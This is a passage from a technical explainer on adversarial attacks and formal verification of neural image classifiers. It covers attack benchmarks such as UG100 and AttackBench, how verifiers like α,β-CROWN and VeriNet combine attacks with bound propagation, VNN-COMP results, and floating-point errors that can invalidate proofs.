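| MNIST C | 3,098 | 4.52% | 8.76% | 4.84% |
| CIFAR-10 A | 18,234 | 1.62% | 4.42% | 0.26% |
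| CIFAR-10 B | 11,330 | 1.44% | 3.17% | 1.38% |
| CIFAR-10 C | 1,922 | 2.11% | 3.10% | 2.35% |

The attack pool overestimated the smallest possible perturbation by an average of 4.09% on MNIST and 2.21% on CIFAR-10. For all six architectures, its estimates were less accurate on networks trained with PGD than on those trained ordinarily. This is a drawback because people usually run these attacks to measure the robustness of adversarially trained networks.

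On CIFAR-10, 98.4% of the pool's distances were within 1/255 of the true distance, where 1/255 is the smallest step in an 8-bit image. This is a loose margin for CIFAR-10, because the distances themselves must often have been only a few steps. FGSM alone was within 1/255 on 69% of images even though it overestimated the average distance by 32%. On MNIST, 79.8% of the pool's distances were within 1/255 of the true distance, and on the worst network only 48.8% were.

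The errors were also consistent. Marro and Lombardi fitted a straight line relating the pool's distances to the true ones, and it accounted for more than 99% of the variation on average (R² of 0.992 on MNIST and 0.997 on CIFAR-10). They point out that an attack which always overestimates by 10% would be as useful as an exact one for many purposes, because its result could be corrected. Their Counter-Attack scheme builds on this idea and runs an attack on each incoming image to check the classifier's robustness there. But a corrected distance is an estimate that may be too high or too low, whereas the uncorrected distance is a guaranteed upper bound.

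These averages leave out the images on which MIPVerify did not reach the optimum within its time limit of up to two hours. The excluded images made up 11.95% of the MNIST cases and 16.30% of the CIFAR-10 cases, but they were distributed very unevenly, and on the ordinary version of CIFAR-10 B the solver finished only 56% of images. If images that are hard for the solver are also hard for attacks, the real overestimate is larger than the table shows. The solver finished every image on all three versions of CIFAR-10 C, so that network offers a check, though only a partial one because it is the smallest network. Its overestimates, 2.11% to 3.10%, are close to the CIFAR-10 average, so the exclusions probably don't hide a large error on networks of this kind.

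Marro and Lombardi released the adversarial examples from the attacks and the solver as a dataset called UG100. Anyone can run a new attack on the same networks and compare its distances with the known optimum.

### Why the pool beats its members

No single attack came as close as the pool did. The next table gives each attack's average overestimate with the slow, carefully tuned settings.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
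|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | 10.9% | 20.0% |
| PGD | 11.0% | 19.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 17.5% | 10.7% |
| Brendel–Bethge | 18.5% | 508.7% |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 6.1% |
| FGSM | 44.4% | 31.8% |
| Uniform noise | 414.5% | 1,206.8% |
| All seven together | 4.1% | 2.2% |

The basic iterative method found no adversarial example at any distance for about 8% of the CIFAR-10 images, so its 20.0% figure covers only the remaining images. PGD was one of the two best attacks on MNIST but was clearly worse than DeepFool on CIFAR-10.

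An attack with a poor average can still improve a pool of attacks if it does well where the others fail. Brendel and Bethge's attack ranked fourth on MNIST, but removing it raised the pool's overestimate from 4.09% to 6.76%, more than removing any other attack did. Removing FGSM and random noise changed nothing. Three attacks (PGD, Carlini–Wagner and Brendel–Bethge) were enough to bring the MNIST overestimate down to 4.71%, and adding the other four lowered it by only another 0.62 percentage points.

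Marro and Lombardi repeated the attacks with faster settings, typically 100 or 200 iterations instead of thousands. This took about eight hours on a desktop computer, while the main experiment, including the exact solver, had used about 45,000 core-hours on a cluster. The faster pool overestimated the smallest perturbation by 4.65% on MNIST and 2.04% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, this was slightly better than the slow pool, probably because of the Brendel–Bethge attack, whose slow settings used 5,000 very small steps. With 200 steps that were a hundred times larger, the attack's overestimate fell from 509% to 51%, and it became much more useful to the pool.

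They also limited some of the attacks to 100, 1,000 and 10,000 calls to the network. DeepFool stood out for giving adequate distances after very few calls. The networks tested had at most three layers of weights, and none was built to mask gradients, so it would be risky to assume that DeepFool does as well on a modern classifier.

### When nobody knows the optimum

Exact solvers can't handle the networks on RobustBench, so attacks on those networks can only be compared with each other. AttackBench, the comparison by Cinà and colleagues, combines the smallest distances that any tested attack found for each image into the results of one imaginary best attack. It then scores each real attack by how close its curve of classifier accuracy against perturbation size comes to the imaginary attack's curve.

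Write ρ for the accuracy on unaltered images and ε₀ for the limit at which the best attack has broken every image. If A is the area under an attack's curve between 0 and ε₀, and A* is the same area for the best attack, the score is

optimality = (ρ·ε₀ − A) / (ρ·ε₀ − A*).

An attack that finds nothing within ε₀ scores 0, and one that matches the best known distance on every image scores 1.

Suppose the classifier misclassifies one of five unmodified images, and the best known distances for the other four are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05. Then ρ is 0.8 and ε₀ is 0.05. The area A* is the sum of the distances divided by five, or 0.022. If a weaker attack finds distances of 0.012, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.07, the last counts only as 0.05 because the curve stops there, and A is 0.0244. The attack's score is 0.0156/0.018, or about 87%, although its average distance is 29% too large. An attack can therefore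 score in the high nineties with larger errors in distance than one might expect, and the score isn't comparable with the percentages from UG100.

Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks. Each attack could use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. In the L∞ norm on CIFAR-10, targeted Auto-PGD scored 97.6% and ordinary Auto-PGD scored 97.5%. In the L2 norm, DDN and Auto-PGD tied at 92.9%, and FMN scored 90.8%. No attack averaged 100% in any norm, as one would expect if different attacks do best on different images.

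In AttackBench, DeepFool scored only 46.8% in the L∞ norm on CIFAR-10, although it was the best single attack on the small CIFAR-10 networks in UG100. The Brendel–Bethge attack came last, at 32%. Both comparisons used the Foolbox implementations of these two attacks, but AttackBench kept the default settings, while Marro and Lombardi spent about three months tuning theirs. AttackBench's networks were also far larger. A ranking of attacks on networks small enough to solve exactly does not necessarily hold for larger ones.

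Some of the differences come from the code rather than the algorithm. With an L1 limit on CIFAR-10, the original version of Auto-PGD scored 90.9%, while the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox scored about 26%. The toolbox version made five random starts by default instead of one, which used up the passes before the search could try smaller limits. On ImageNet with the L∞ norm, changing the default loss from cross-entropy to DLR raised Auto-PGD's score from 39.1% to 97%.

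The best known attack may not find the smallest possible perturbation. If the nearest adversarial example is at distance 0.01 and the best any attack in the collection finds is 0.03, an attack that finds 0.03 gets a perfect score for that image, even though its distance is three times too large. UG100 shows a smaller error of this kind. Its combined pool of attacks would score 100% against itself, but it overestimated the true distance by 2% to 4%. The corresponding error on large networks is unknown. Adding a new attack can reveal part of it, and AttackBench then lowers the scores of the old attacks.

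### Dividing a budget among attacks

AttackBench gives every attack the same number of passes, which is fair for a ranking but wasteful for an evaluation. Scionis and colleagues use AttackBench's index to divide a fixed number of passes among attacks. Their procedure starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds the passes that raise the average score most per pass. If 200 more passes for FMN would add 0.4 points and 100 more for Auto-PGD would add 0.3, the procedure adds the 100 for Auto-PGD. An attack that mostly repeats what the others have already found adds little, however well it does alone. This may be why DDN, which tied for first place in AttackBench, received no passes.

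The mixtures were chosen on 17 robust networks and tested on 13 others, with 1,000 images per network and budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image. AutoAttack's curve for each network joins its results at ten perturbation limits. With 12,000 passes, the mixture's score was at least as high as AutoAttack's on all 13 test networks for L1, 12 for L2 and 10 for L∞.

The advantage is smaller at the single limit that RobustBench uses for each norm. The L2 mixture still did at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13 networks, and reduced accuracy by 1.5 points more on average. For L∞, the most studied norm, the mixture matched or beat AutoAttack on only five networks, and AutoAttack was 0.2 points stronger on average. AutoAttack also needed fewer passes there, at most about 6,700 per image, because it stops once the network misclassifies the image.

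An attack with a high score can still miss adversarial examples. In one of the L∞ results, the 12,000-pass mixture scored 99.37% on an ImageNet network and left 33.1% of images correctly classified, whereas AutoAttack left 32.2%. The mixture therefore missed adversarial examples within the standard limit for at least nine of the 1,000 photographs. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their best known distances are empirical and come only from gradient attacks, so the method isn't reliable for defences that mask gradients.

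They suggest using the mixture that takes the least computation to reject weak defences early. More passes can only lower a network's curve, so if a new network's curve after 4,000 passes is already below an older network's curve after 12,000, the new network's remaining 8,000 passes cannot reverse the order. This is a sensible way to save computation, but it doesn't prove that the older network is more robust, because its curve is also an upper bound and a better attack might lower it below the new network's.

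### Closing in from both sides

A certificate can limit an attack's error even without an exact solution. Suppose a verifier certifies an image up to a distance of 0.5 and an attack finds an adversarial example at 1.0. The true boundary distance could be 0.95, close to the attack's result, or 0.52, close to the certified bound, in which case the attack overestimated the distance by 92%. The two measurements would be the same in either case. Marro and Lombardi discarded the images that MIPVerify had not finished because either end of the interval could be far from the true distance.

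Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Et Tu Certifications*, tried to narrow such intervals with an attack that uses the certificates themselves. Most of their tests were on classifiers protected by randomised smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and returns the most frequent label. If p₁ is a lower bound on the share of the top class, p₂ an upper bound on the share of the next, and σ the standard deviation of the noise, the certified L2 radius is

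r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into the corresponding point on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is about 0.64. The shares come from sampling, so the certificate holds with high confidence and not with certainty.

The attack has two stages. While the label is still correct, it follows the gradient that brings the top two shares together. It makes each step longer than the certified radius at the current point, because no adversarial example can lie inside that radius. Once the label changes, the attack uses the certified radius to move back towards the image. Suppose it reaches a misclassified point 0.9 from the image, where the certified radius is 0.06. Every point within 0.06 has the same wrong label, so the attack can move almost that far towards the image and still have an adversarial example, now about 0.84 away. It repeats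 this until the moves become negligible. It never switches to another wrong class in this stage, so it can miss a closer example in one of those classes.

The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5. The last column shows how far an attack's adversarial examples typically lie beyond the certified radius, counting only successful attacks.

| Attack | Success rate | Median L2 distance | Excess over certified radius |
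|---|---|---|---|
| Certification-aware | 91% | 0.83 | 56% |
| PGD | 92% | 0.92 | 72% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 98% | 3.13 | 432% |
| AutoAttack | 94% | 4.00 | 493% |
| DeepFool | 88% | 2.44 | 504% |

Someone who had run only Carlini–Wagner would have seen an interval stretching from the certified radius to more than five times that radius, and might have blamed the certificate. The better attack shows that most of that width came from the attack. (AutoAttack looks poor partly because it doesn't look for the smallest change, and Cullen and colleagues tuned it less than the first three.)

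This comparison alone cannot show how much of the remaining 56% gap comes from the attack and how much from the certificate. For a typical image, the new attack overestimates the distance to the decision boundary by 0 to 56%, and the certified radius underestimates it by 0 to 36%. A better attack, a better certificate or an exact solution would narrow these ranges.

When Cullen and colleagues doubled the noise, the average excess over the certified radius rose from 82% to 90% on MNIST and from 127% to 157% on ImageNet. They expected more noise to smooth the gradients and make the attack easier, so they suggest that the certificates became looser. They may be right, but the attack may instead have become less accurate. The averages also cover different sets of images, because they leave out those on which the attack failed and so gave no upper bound. As the noise doubled, the attack's success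 rate rose from 90% to 97% on MNIST and fell from 63% to 52% on ImageNet.

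## Why does a verifier attack a network before trying to prove anything about it?

Verifiers commonly run a fast attack first because the classifier may not be locally robust for the given image and perturbation limit. If it isn't, no proof of robustness exists, and any time spent looking for one is wasted. In such cases, the attack often finds an adversarial image that disproves robustness within a few gradient steps.

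Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, rank the verifier α,β-CROWN first among the seven tools they evaluated. Its developers describe how it works in a tutorial for control engineers, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. The usual order is:

1. PGD starts from a large batch of points in the permitted region and lowers the margin. If any point reaches a negative margin, the verifier returns it as a counterexample and stops.
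2. Bound propagation computes a lower bound on the margin over the whole region. If the bound is positive, the verifier reports a proof and stops.
3. Branch and bound divides the region into pieces, computes a bound for each, and attacks the pieces it has not yet proved. It ends with a proof, a counterexample or, if time runs out, "unknown".

The first stage works for any property of the form "F(x) > 0 for every x in a box", where a box gives each input value its own range. For local robustness under an L∞ limit, F is the margin. Other properties can also be written this way. For example, "if ‖x‖ ≤ 1, then g(x) ≤ 0" fails only where ‖x‖ ≤ 1 and g(x) > 0, so an attack can try to push the larger of ‖x‖ − 1 and −g(x) below zero.

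### Bounding the margin with straight lines

In a simple ReLU network, everything except the ReLUs is linear, so bound propagation replaces each ReLU with straight lines. Suppose the input z to a ReLU always lies between ℓ and u. If u is at most 0, the output is always 0, and if ℓ is at least 0, the output is always z. In the remaining case, two lines enclose the output:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − ℓ)/(u − ℓ),

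where α can be any number from 0 to 1.

The calculation starts at the margin, which is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs, and works backwards. It replaces each ReLU with its lower line if its weight is positive, because a smaller output then means a smaller margin, and with its upper line if its weight is negative. This gives a lower bound that is linear in the previous layer's outputs. Repeating the substitution layer by layer gives a bound that is linear in the image itself. This bound reaches its minimum over the box when each pixel value with a positive coefficient is at the bottom of its range and each one with a negative coefficient is at the top. FGSM chooses pixel values by the same rule, which is exact for a linear function.

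The limits ℓ and u come from applying the same procedure to the part of the network before each ReLU. Li and colleagues compare the running time of one backward sweep to that of an ordinary gradient computation.

Take a classifier with one pixel and the margin

m(x) = 0.1 + ReLU(x) − 0.5x, for x from −1 to 1.

The margin is 0.1 − 0.5x below zero and 0.1 + 0.5x above it, so its lowest value is 0.1, at x = 0. An attack that starts at x = 0.8 and takes steps of 0.25 moves to 0.55, 0.3 and then 0.05, where the margin is 0.125. After that it steps back and forth across zero. No attack can push the margin below 0.1, but an attacker who sees only the points visited cannot tell whether the margin is lower somewhere else.

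ReLU(x) has a positive weight, so the verifier replaces it with the line αx to compute the lower bound. With α = 0, the bound is 0.1 − 0.5x, which falls to −0.4 at x = 1. A negative lower bound is inconclusive. The real margin at x = 1 is 0.6, so this point is a spurious counterexample, which means it violates the property in the verifier's approximation but not in the network itself.

Splitting the range at x = 0 removes the approximation. On the left half, the ReLU outputs 0 and the margin is 0.1 − 0.5x. On the right half, the ReLU outputs x and the margin is 0.1 + 0.5x. The margin is at least 0.1 on both halves, which together cover every permitted input, so the classifier is locally robust.

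A better choice of line would have made the split unnecessary. With α = 0.5, the bound is 0.1 everywhere. The α in the verifier's name refers to this freedom, and α,β-CROWN tunes the slopes by gradient ascent. But tuning isn't always enough. Consider

m(x) = 0.1 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

on the same range, where the lowest margin is again 0.1. Working with plain ranges, the first ReLU lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so the margin is at least −0.4. This cruder method, interval bound propagation, ignores the fact that both ReLUs depend on the same x. Linear bounds keep track of that. The upper line for the second ReLU is 0.25(x + 1), which gives

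m(x) ≥ −0.15 + (α − 0.25)x.

The best slope, α = 0.25, raises the bound from −0.4 to −0.15, which is still inconclusive. Splitting at x = 0 proves that the margin is positive. On the left, both ReLUs output 0, so the margin is exactly 0.1. On the right, the first ReLU outputs x and the upper line for the second becomes 0.5x, so the margin is at least 0.1 + 0.5x.

### Splitting until every piece has a proof

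Branch and bound does this systematically. It keeps a list of unproven pieces, starting with the whole region. It takes a batch from the list and computes a lower bound on the margin for each piece. It drops the pieces with a positive bound, cuts each of the others in two, and returns the halves to the list. Splitting helps because the lines fit more closely on smaller pieces, and more of the ReLUs stay on one side of zero, where they need no approximation. If the list empties, the property holds.

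The choice of cut affects how fast the bounds improve. One rule halves the widest input range. Another also uses the linear bound, cutting the input with the largest |aᵢ|(uᵢ − ℓᵢ), where aᵢ is the coefficient of input i, because that input contributes most to the spread of the bound. α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor (GPU).

Cutting the input range is practical only when there are few inputs. Halving the range of each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image would produce 2³⁰⁷² pieces. For networks with many inputs, verifiers can split on the ReLUs instead. One branch assumes that a ReLU's input is negative, and the other assumes that it is positive. The β in α,β-CROWN refers to the technique that builds these assumptions into the bounds. In the two one-pixel examples, cutting at x = 0 split both the input and a ReLU.

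The attacks in this third stage are more likely to succeed than the opening one, because a smaller piece leaves fewer places for the search to get stuck. With the earlier margin 1 − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5) on the range from −1 to 1, a random start succeeds a quarter of the time. After one cut at x = 0, the left half has a proof, and half of the random starts on the right succeed. After a second cut at 0.5, only the piece from 0.5 to 1 remains, and PGD succeeds from practically any start. The bounds ensure that the verifier misses no counterexample, although Li and colleagues give this as the purpose of the extra attacks. An attack on a small piece can also fail, but the piece then stays on the list unless the bounds prove it safe.

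### What the opening attack saves

If the constant in the first example is −0.1 instead of 0.1, the margin is negative for every x between −0.2 and 0.2, and the attack that starts at 0.8 finds an adversarial example at its third step, at x = 0.05. A search for a proof could never finish, because however finely it splits the range, at least one piece contains x = 0, where the margin is −0.1, and no sound lower bound for that piece can be positive. Without an attack or some other way of testing actual points, branch and bound would keep splitting until time ran out.

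The competition's benchmark on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, illustrates how much time an attack could save. Each case has a time limit of 100 seconds, and around 18% have adversarial examples. If branch and bound would otherwise use the full time on those, an attack that found them all would save an average of about 18 seconds per case. Running the attack on every case would therefore save time overall if it took less than that on average, even though it finds nothing in the other 82%.

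The number of classes also favours the attacker. To prove a ten-class classifier robust, the verifier must show that none of the nine wrong classes can score higher than the correct one anywhere in the region, which α,β-CROWN treats as nine separate conditions. To refute robustness, the attacker needs only one input in the region where any wrong class scores higher.

There is less reason to attack before bound propagation, the second stage, than before branch and bound, the third, because a simple round of bound propagation also takes little compute. Li and colleagues say that verifiers and attacks can run in different orders depending on the problem. It matters more that both the attack and bound propagation run before branch and bound. If the bounds are inconclusive, branch and bound can still start from the ranges already computed for each ReLU.

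### An early attack-first framework

*Formal Verification of the Adversarial Robustness Property of Deep Neural Networks* (Smith, 2020) presents a framework built on the assumption that adversarial examples are common and easy to generate. If a region is too large to verify directly, the framework divides it into pieces and tests candidate points in each. A verifier handles the pieces that become small enough. The framework keeps searching after it finds the first adversarial example, because Smith wanted a well-spread collection of them for retraining the network.

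Ordinary FGSM is poorly suited to producing such a collection because it always moves a given starting image in the same direction. Smith's randomised version moves only some of the input values according to the sign of the gradient and moves the rest up or down at random, unlike the usual random start followed by a full gradient step. In the better-performing variant, the values with the largest gradients follow the sign. For example, if the gradient of the loss is (0.9, −0.5, 0.02, −0.01) and half the values follow the sign, the first two move by +ε and −ε, while the other two can move in any of four combinations. The predicted rise in the loss is 1.43ε for plain FGSM and 1.37ε for the worst of the four combinations, so the attack gets four candidates while giving up at most about 4% of the predicted rise.

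Smith's program found far more adversarial examples when the values that followed the gradient were those with the largest gradients than when it picked them at random. On CIFAR-10, with 30% of the values following the gradient, it found 98,989 examples in five minutes using the values with the largest gradients and 12 using randomly chosen values. On MNIST, with half the values following the gradient, the counts were 1,077 and 70, respectively.

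The framework was much worse at proving robustness than at finding adversarial examples. Its verifier checked every possible point in a piece and gave up on pieces with more than about 10,000 points. If colour values can change by up to 8/255, three freely changing values allow 4,913 combinations, but four allow 83,521, which is over the cutoff. After the five minutes, the MNIST run with 1,077 adversarial examples still had 80,225 unverified regions. Smith calls the exhaustive search the main bottleneck. The attack's observed success rate was also at most about 80%, so even a fast first stage that works well leaves many cases that need a capable verifier.

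### Counterexamples and proofs in competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has run every year since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers of the Lisbon edition ran all tools on standard hardware, with settings supplied by the tools' developers.

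The 2025 edition had 16 benchmarks in its regular track, from image classifiers to aircraft collision avoidance. Each case consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. Tools earned 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, lost 150 for an incorrect result, and got zero for a timeout or "unknown". Speed earned no bonus, so an opening attack improved a tool's score only by settling cases that would otherwise have run out of time.

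These are the regular track's results:

| Tool | Counterexamples | Accepted "holds" results | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,082 | 1,493 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,055 | 1,382 | 5 |
| PyRAT | 1,018 | 1,074 | 0 |
| CORA | 946 | 926 | 2 |
| nnenum | 786 | 810 | 0 |
| NNV | 354 | 747 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 317 | 1,122 | 55 |

Counterexamples made up 42% of the cases that α,β-CROWN settled. The totals don't separate counterexamples found by the opening attack from those found during branch and bound, so they don't show how much the attack contributed. They do suggest that the leading tools differ more in their ability to prove than to refute. PyRAT found 94% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 72% as many proofs, although it entered one fewer benchmark.

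NNV, like the winner, attacks first. It tests a fixed number of sample inputs and turns to proof methods only if none of them violates the property.

SobolBox searched for violations but had no method of proof. It treated the network as a black box, spread sample points evenly through the permitted region, and improved the most promising ones with a local optimiser. If it found no violation, it could still report that the property held, a result its author describes as "high-confidence but unsound".

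Most of those claims went uncontradicted. The organisers generally didn't know the right answer in advance, so when tools disagreed, they accepted a claimed violation only if the tool supplied a valid counterexample. Without one, a "holds" result stood. 1,122 of SobolBox's "holds" results stood, the third-highest total in the competition, but that doesn't make them proofs. A correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150, so guessing "holds" after a failed search gains points on average if more than 15 in 16 guesses go unrefuted. SobolBox's 55 incorrect results and last place show the risk, but an unrefuted guess earned the same points as a proof.

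### Benchmarks that attacks have already filtered

A benchmark full of cases that are easy to refute would mostly measure how quickly each tool can run PGD. Designers therefore often run an attack first and discard the cases it solves. One competition benchmark consists of two small vision transformers, image classifiers built on the attention mechanism of language models, with CIFAR-10 images and an L∞ limit of 1/255. The α,β-CROWN team removed every image for which PGD found an adversarial example in 100 steps with 1,000 restarts, or up to 100,000 gradient steps per image. They also removed the images that plain bound propagation could easily verify. They then drew 100 of the remaining images for each network.

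The filter leaves the cases that neither fast stage can settle, which should separate good verifiers from mediocre ones. Because the designers chose the images by how hard they are to settle, the share that a tool proves robust doesn't measure the network's robust accuracy. The set is also nearly useless for catching false proofs. If a program printed "robust" for every image, hardly any competing tool could find a counterexample. The team acknowledges this weakness. In the CIFAR-100 benchmark, it removed the cases that plain bound propagation could verify but kept the 18% with adversarial examples, partly to expose unsound tools.

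Filtering a benchmark with an attack can also hide that attack's weakness. In one benchmark on electrical power systems, the size of the permitted change and the violation it had to cause were adjusted according to whether a simple PGD attack succeeded easily. The finished cases therefore resist that attack, but a stronger one could still refute some of them, so nobody can assume that every surviving property is true.

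SoundnessBench contains properties with planted counterexamples. In the 2025 competition, all of its properties were false, so a verifier that claimed one held probably had a bug.

PGD can miss a known counterexample even when the classifier is a simple formula, as it did with the classifier based on the smallest of ten inputs. A sound verifier may fail to settle such a case, but it can't prove the classifier robust. A verifier that treats a failed attack as a proof, or that has a programming error in its bounds, may well report that the classifier is robust.

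In 2025, the competition still settled disagreements between tools by checking whether any of them had found a valid counterexample, even when the correct answer was known. A false proof could therefore go unpunished if every tool missed the planted counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues say the organisers will explore using known answers directly in the scoring.

Another benchmark, SAT ReLU, tests whether a tool can correctly report both "violated" and "holds". Its designer generated 100 logical formulas, half of which have a solution, and turned each into a network with up to 100 inputs. A counterexample exists only if some assignment of zeros and ones to the inputs satisfies the formula, and 100 inputs allow 2¹⁰⁰ assignments. The property holds for the 50 formulas without a solution and is violated for the rest, so a tool that always gives the same answer would be wrong on half of the benchmark.

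### Counterexamples that fail on another computer

Checking a counterexample means running the network on it and seeing whether the property fails. In the 2025 competition, however, the organisers found that the same input could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another, a problem they had not noticed in earlier years.

Rounding can change a counterexample's margin from one computer to another. Ordinary 32-bit numbers hold about seven significant digits, so the order of additions can affect the result. Adding 0.00000004 to 1 gives exactly 1, because the change is too small to register, and adding it again still gives 1. If the two small numbers are added together first, their sum is large enough to register, and the result is about 1.00000012. Different processors and software libraries add in different orders, so a margin of −0.0000001 on one can be positive on another.

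The organisers therefore published two sets of results. In the first, shown in the table above, a counterexample counted only if it violated the property exactly on the evaluation machine. The second allowed a tolerance of 0.000001. With the tolerance, SobolBox's accepted "holds" results fell from 1,122 to 740, and its incorrect results rose from 55 to 437. Incorrect results also rose for some tools with real proof methods, from 0 to 19 for NNV, 2 to 20 for CORA, 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT and 0 to 2 for PyRAT. α,β-CROWN and nnenum still had none.

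The tolerance isn't clearly the fairer rule. A counterexample that misses by less than a millionth may be a real violation on the machine that found it. Or it may not violate the property on any machine, in which case the property was true and the tool that proved it was correct. An attack can avoid most of these disputes by continuing past its first success until the margin is clearly negative, unless the lowest margin in the region is only just below zero.

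A successful attack proves that the network fails on the implementation that ran the attack. The choice of implementation hardly matters with a margin of −0.3, but with a margin of −0.0000001, the result may not hold for the deployed system.

### Adversarial examples for networks with a proof

Rounding can also invalidate proofs. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for adversarial examples in places where the complete verifier MIPVerify had claimed that none existed. They trained small networks on PGD examples, with certified accuracies of 94.63% on MNIST at a limit of 0.1 and 44.73% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Their attack had three steps:

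1. Take an image that the verifier calls robust and darken it until the verifier is on the point of changing its answer. The search narrows down the brightness to within one ten-millionth.
2. Use the verifier to find the input near this darkened image with almost the lowest margin. By the verifier's calculation, the margin there is still positive, but often only barely.
3. Make tiny random changes to that input, keeping those that lower the margin on the real network, until rounding errors push it below zero.

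The third step doesn't follow a gradient. At this scale, the scores change unpredictably because rounding, rather than the network's structure, determines how they change.

Jia and Rinard tested 32 images from each dataset on five implementations of the network's convolutions, two on CPUs and three on GPUs. They found adversarial examples in 82 of the 320 cases, with at least one for every implementation. The most vulnerable implementation, with 32 of the 82, used the Winograd algorithm, which is faster but makes larger rounding errors. In 18 cases the input from the second step was misclassified before any random changes. Many of the failures occurred because the verifier ran out of time in the second step.

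These proofs are false, since the adversarial examples lie within the stated limit. But Jia and Rinard had to look for images right at the edge of robustness, so their result doesn't mean that a quarter of MIPVerify's certificates for ordinary test images are wrong. The result matters most when an attacker can choose the original image as well as the change to it, or when a system relies on the proof for every input it receives.

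An incomplete verifier was harder to fool. CROWN, an earlier bound-propagation method, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones. Its bounds were so loose that it failed to certify images long before the margin became small enough for rounding to matter.

Jia and Rinard could still fool CROWN by designing the network themselves. When ReLUs are always active, a verifier can merge the layers around them into one. The merged layer is equivalent in exact arithmetic but rounds differently from the layer-by-layer computation. They built a network with two scores, one fixed at 0.0000001 and the other equal to 0 in exact arithmetic for every permitted input. CROWN correctly proved this for exact arithmetic, but rounding on a real computer could lift the second score above the first. Jia and Rinard found adversarial examples on all five implementations. Someone who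 submits a network for certification could hide a weakness in this way.

Jia and Rinard argue that leaving a margin, for example by proving robustness at 0.1 and claiming it only at 0.09999, does not give a guarantee, because nobody has shown how large the rounding error can be, and a malicious designer can increase it by scaling up the network's scores. Exact arithmetic would remove the verifier's own errors, but it would probably be too slow, and the proof would apply only to a network that also ran in exact arithmetic. It is more practical for the verifier to round every bound in the safe direction and allow for the deployed network's rounding errors, but the proof then depends on how the deployed software does its arithmetic, and switching to a faster convolution algorithm can invalidate it. Networks restricted to coarse, evenly spaced values avoid the problem because the computer can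 round away any error before it builds up, but researchers have studied how to train and verify them much less.

Some tools already account for rounding. PyRAT's developers, for example, say its bounds remain sound in floating-point arithmetic. The competition, however, accepts a claimed proof on trust until another tool refutes it, while a claimed counterexample has to pass a test. Kaulen and colleagues' longer-term goals include requiring verifiers to supply their proofs too.

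## How do attacks steer the search inside a verifier?

During branch and bound, each unproven piece has a negative lower bound on the margin. Calculating that bound also yields the input where the verifier's approximation puts the margin lowest. This input is often not a real counterexample, but it can be a better place to start an attack than the original image.

### From a spurious counterexample to a real one

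Any gradient attack that starts at x = 0 fails on the classifier with margin 1 − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5), for x from −1 to 1, because the gradient there is zero. The verifier replaces the ReLU with its upper line, 0.25(x + 1), which gives the lower bound −x, and this bound has no flat region. It is lowest at x = 1, where the real margin is −1, so the verifier finds a counterexample without any search.

With a second ReLU, the margin could be

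m(x) = 1 − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5) + 6·ReLU(x − 0.8).

If the verifier uses zero as the lower line for the new ReLU, the bound is still −x and its lowest point is still x = 1. But the real margin there is now 0.2, so the point is a spurious counterexample. The margin's gradient there is 2, and a descent step of 0.15 leads to x = 0.85, where the margin is −0.1, while an attack starting from x = 0 would still be stuck.

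*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search* (Henriksen and Lomuscio, 2020) builds this exchange into a verifier called VeriNet, which handles each piece as follows.

1. Bound propagation computes a linear bound on how far each wrong class's score can rise relative to the correct one.
2. For each wrong class, a linear-programming solver looks for an input at which the bound allows that class to catch up. If no wrong class has such an input, the piece has a proof.
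3. VeriNet runs the real network on the inputs that the solver found. If the network misclassifies one, VeriNet returns it as a counterexample and stops.
4. Otherwise, gradient descent starts from each spurious input and lowers the correct class's score relative to the wrong one. After every step, VeriNet clips the input to the permitted range and checks the label.
5. If the descent stalls or runs out of steps, VeriNet splits the piece on the ReLU whose approximation error does most to loosen the final bounds. It then repeats the process on both halves, leaving out any wrong class that the solver has already excluded.

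Henriksen and Lomuscio compared VeriNet with Neurify, an earlier complete verifier, on three fully connected MNIST networks with 48 to 1,024 ReLUs. In all 453 cases where the network wasn't robust, VeriNet found a counterexample in under a second, while Neurify reached its one-hour limit on several. With each timeout counted as 3,600 seconds, VeriNet was 4,068 times as fast overall. That ratio depends heavily on the time limit, since a shorter limit would have reduced Neurify's total and left VeriNet's almost unchanged.

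VeriNet had to split in only one of the 453 cases it refuted, so Henriksen and Lomuscio credit almost all of the speed-up to the gradient search. They did not compare it with PGD from random starting points, which might have refuted many of the same cases. In the 810 cases where the property held, VeriNet was about ten times as fast on most images that needed splitting. The attack can't have caused that gain, which Henriksen and Lomuscio attribute to the way VeriNet chooses which ReLU to split.

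On a CIFAR-10 network with 56,384 ReLUs, VeriNet tried 50 images at each of several perturbation limits. With a limit of 0.1 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, it proved 43 images robust, refuted 5 and left 2 undecided. With a limit of 1, it proved none robust but refuted 23.

### Searching over ReLUs instead of pixels

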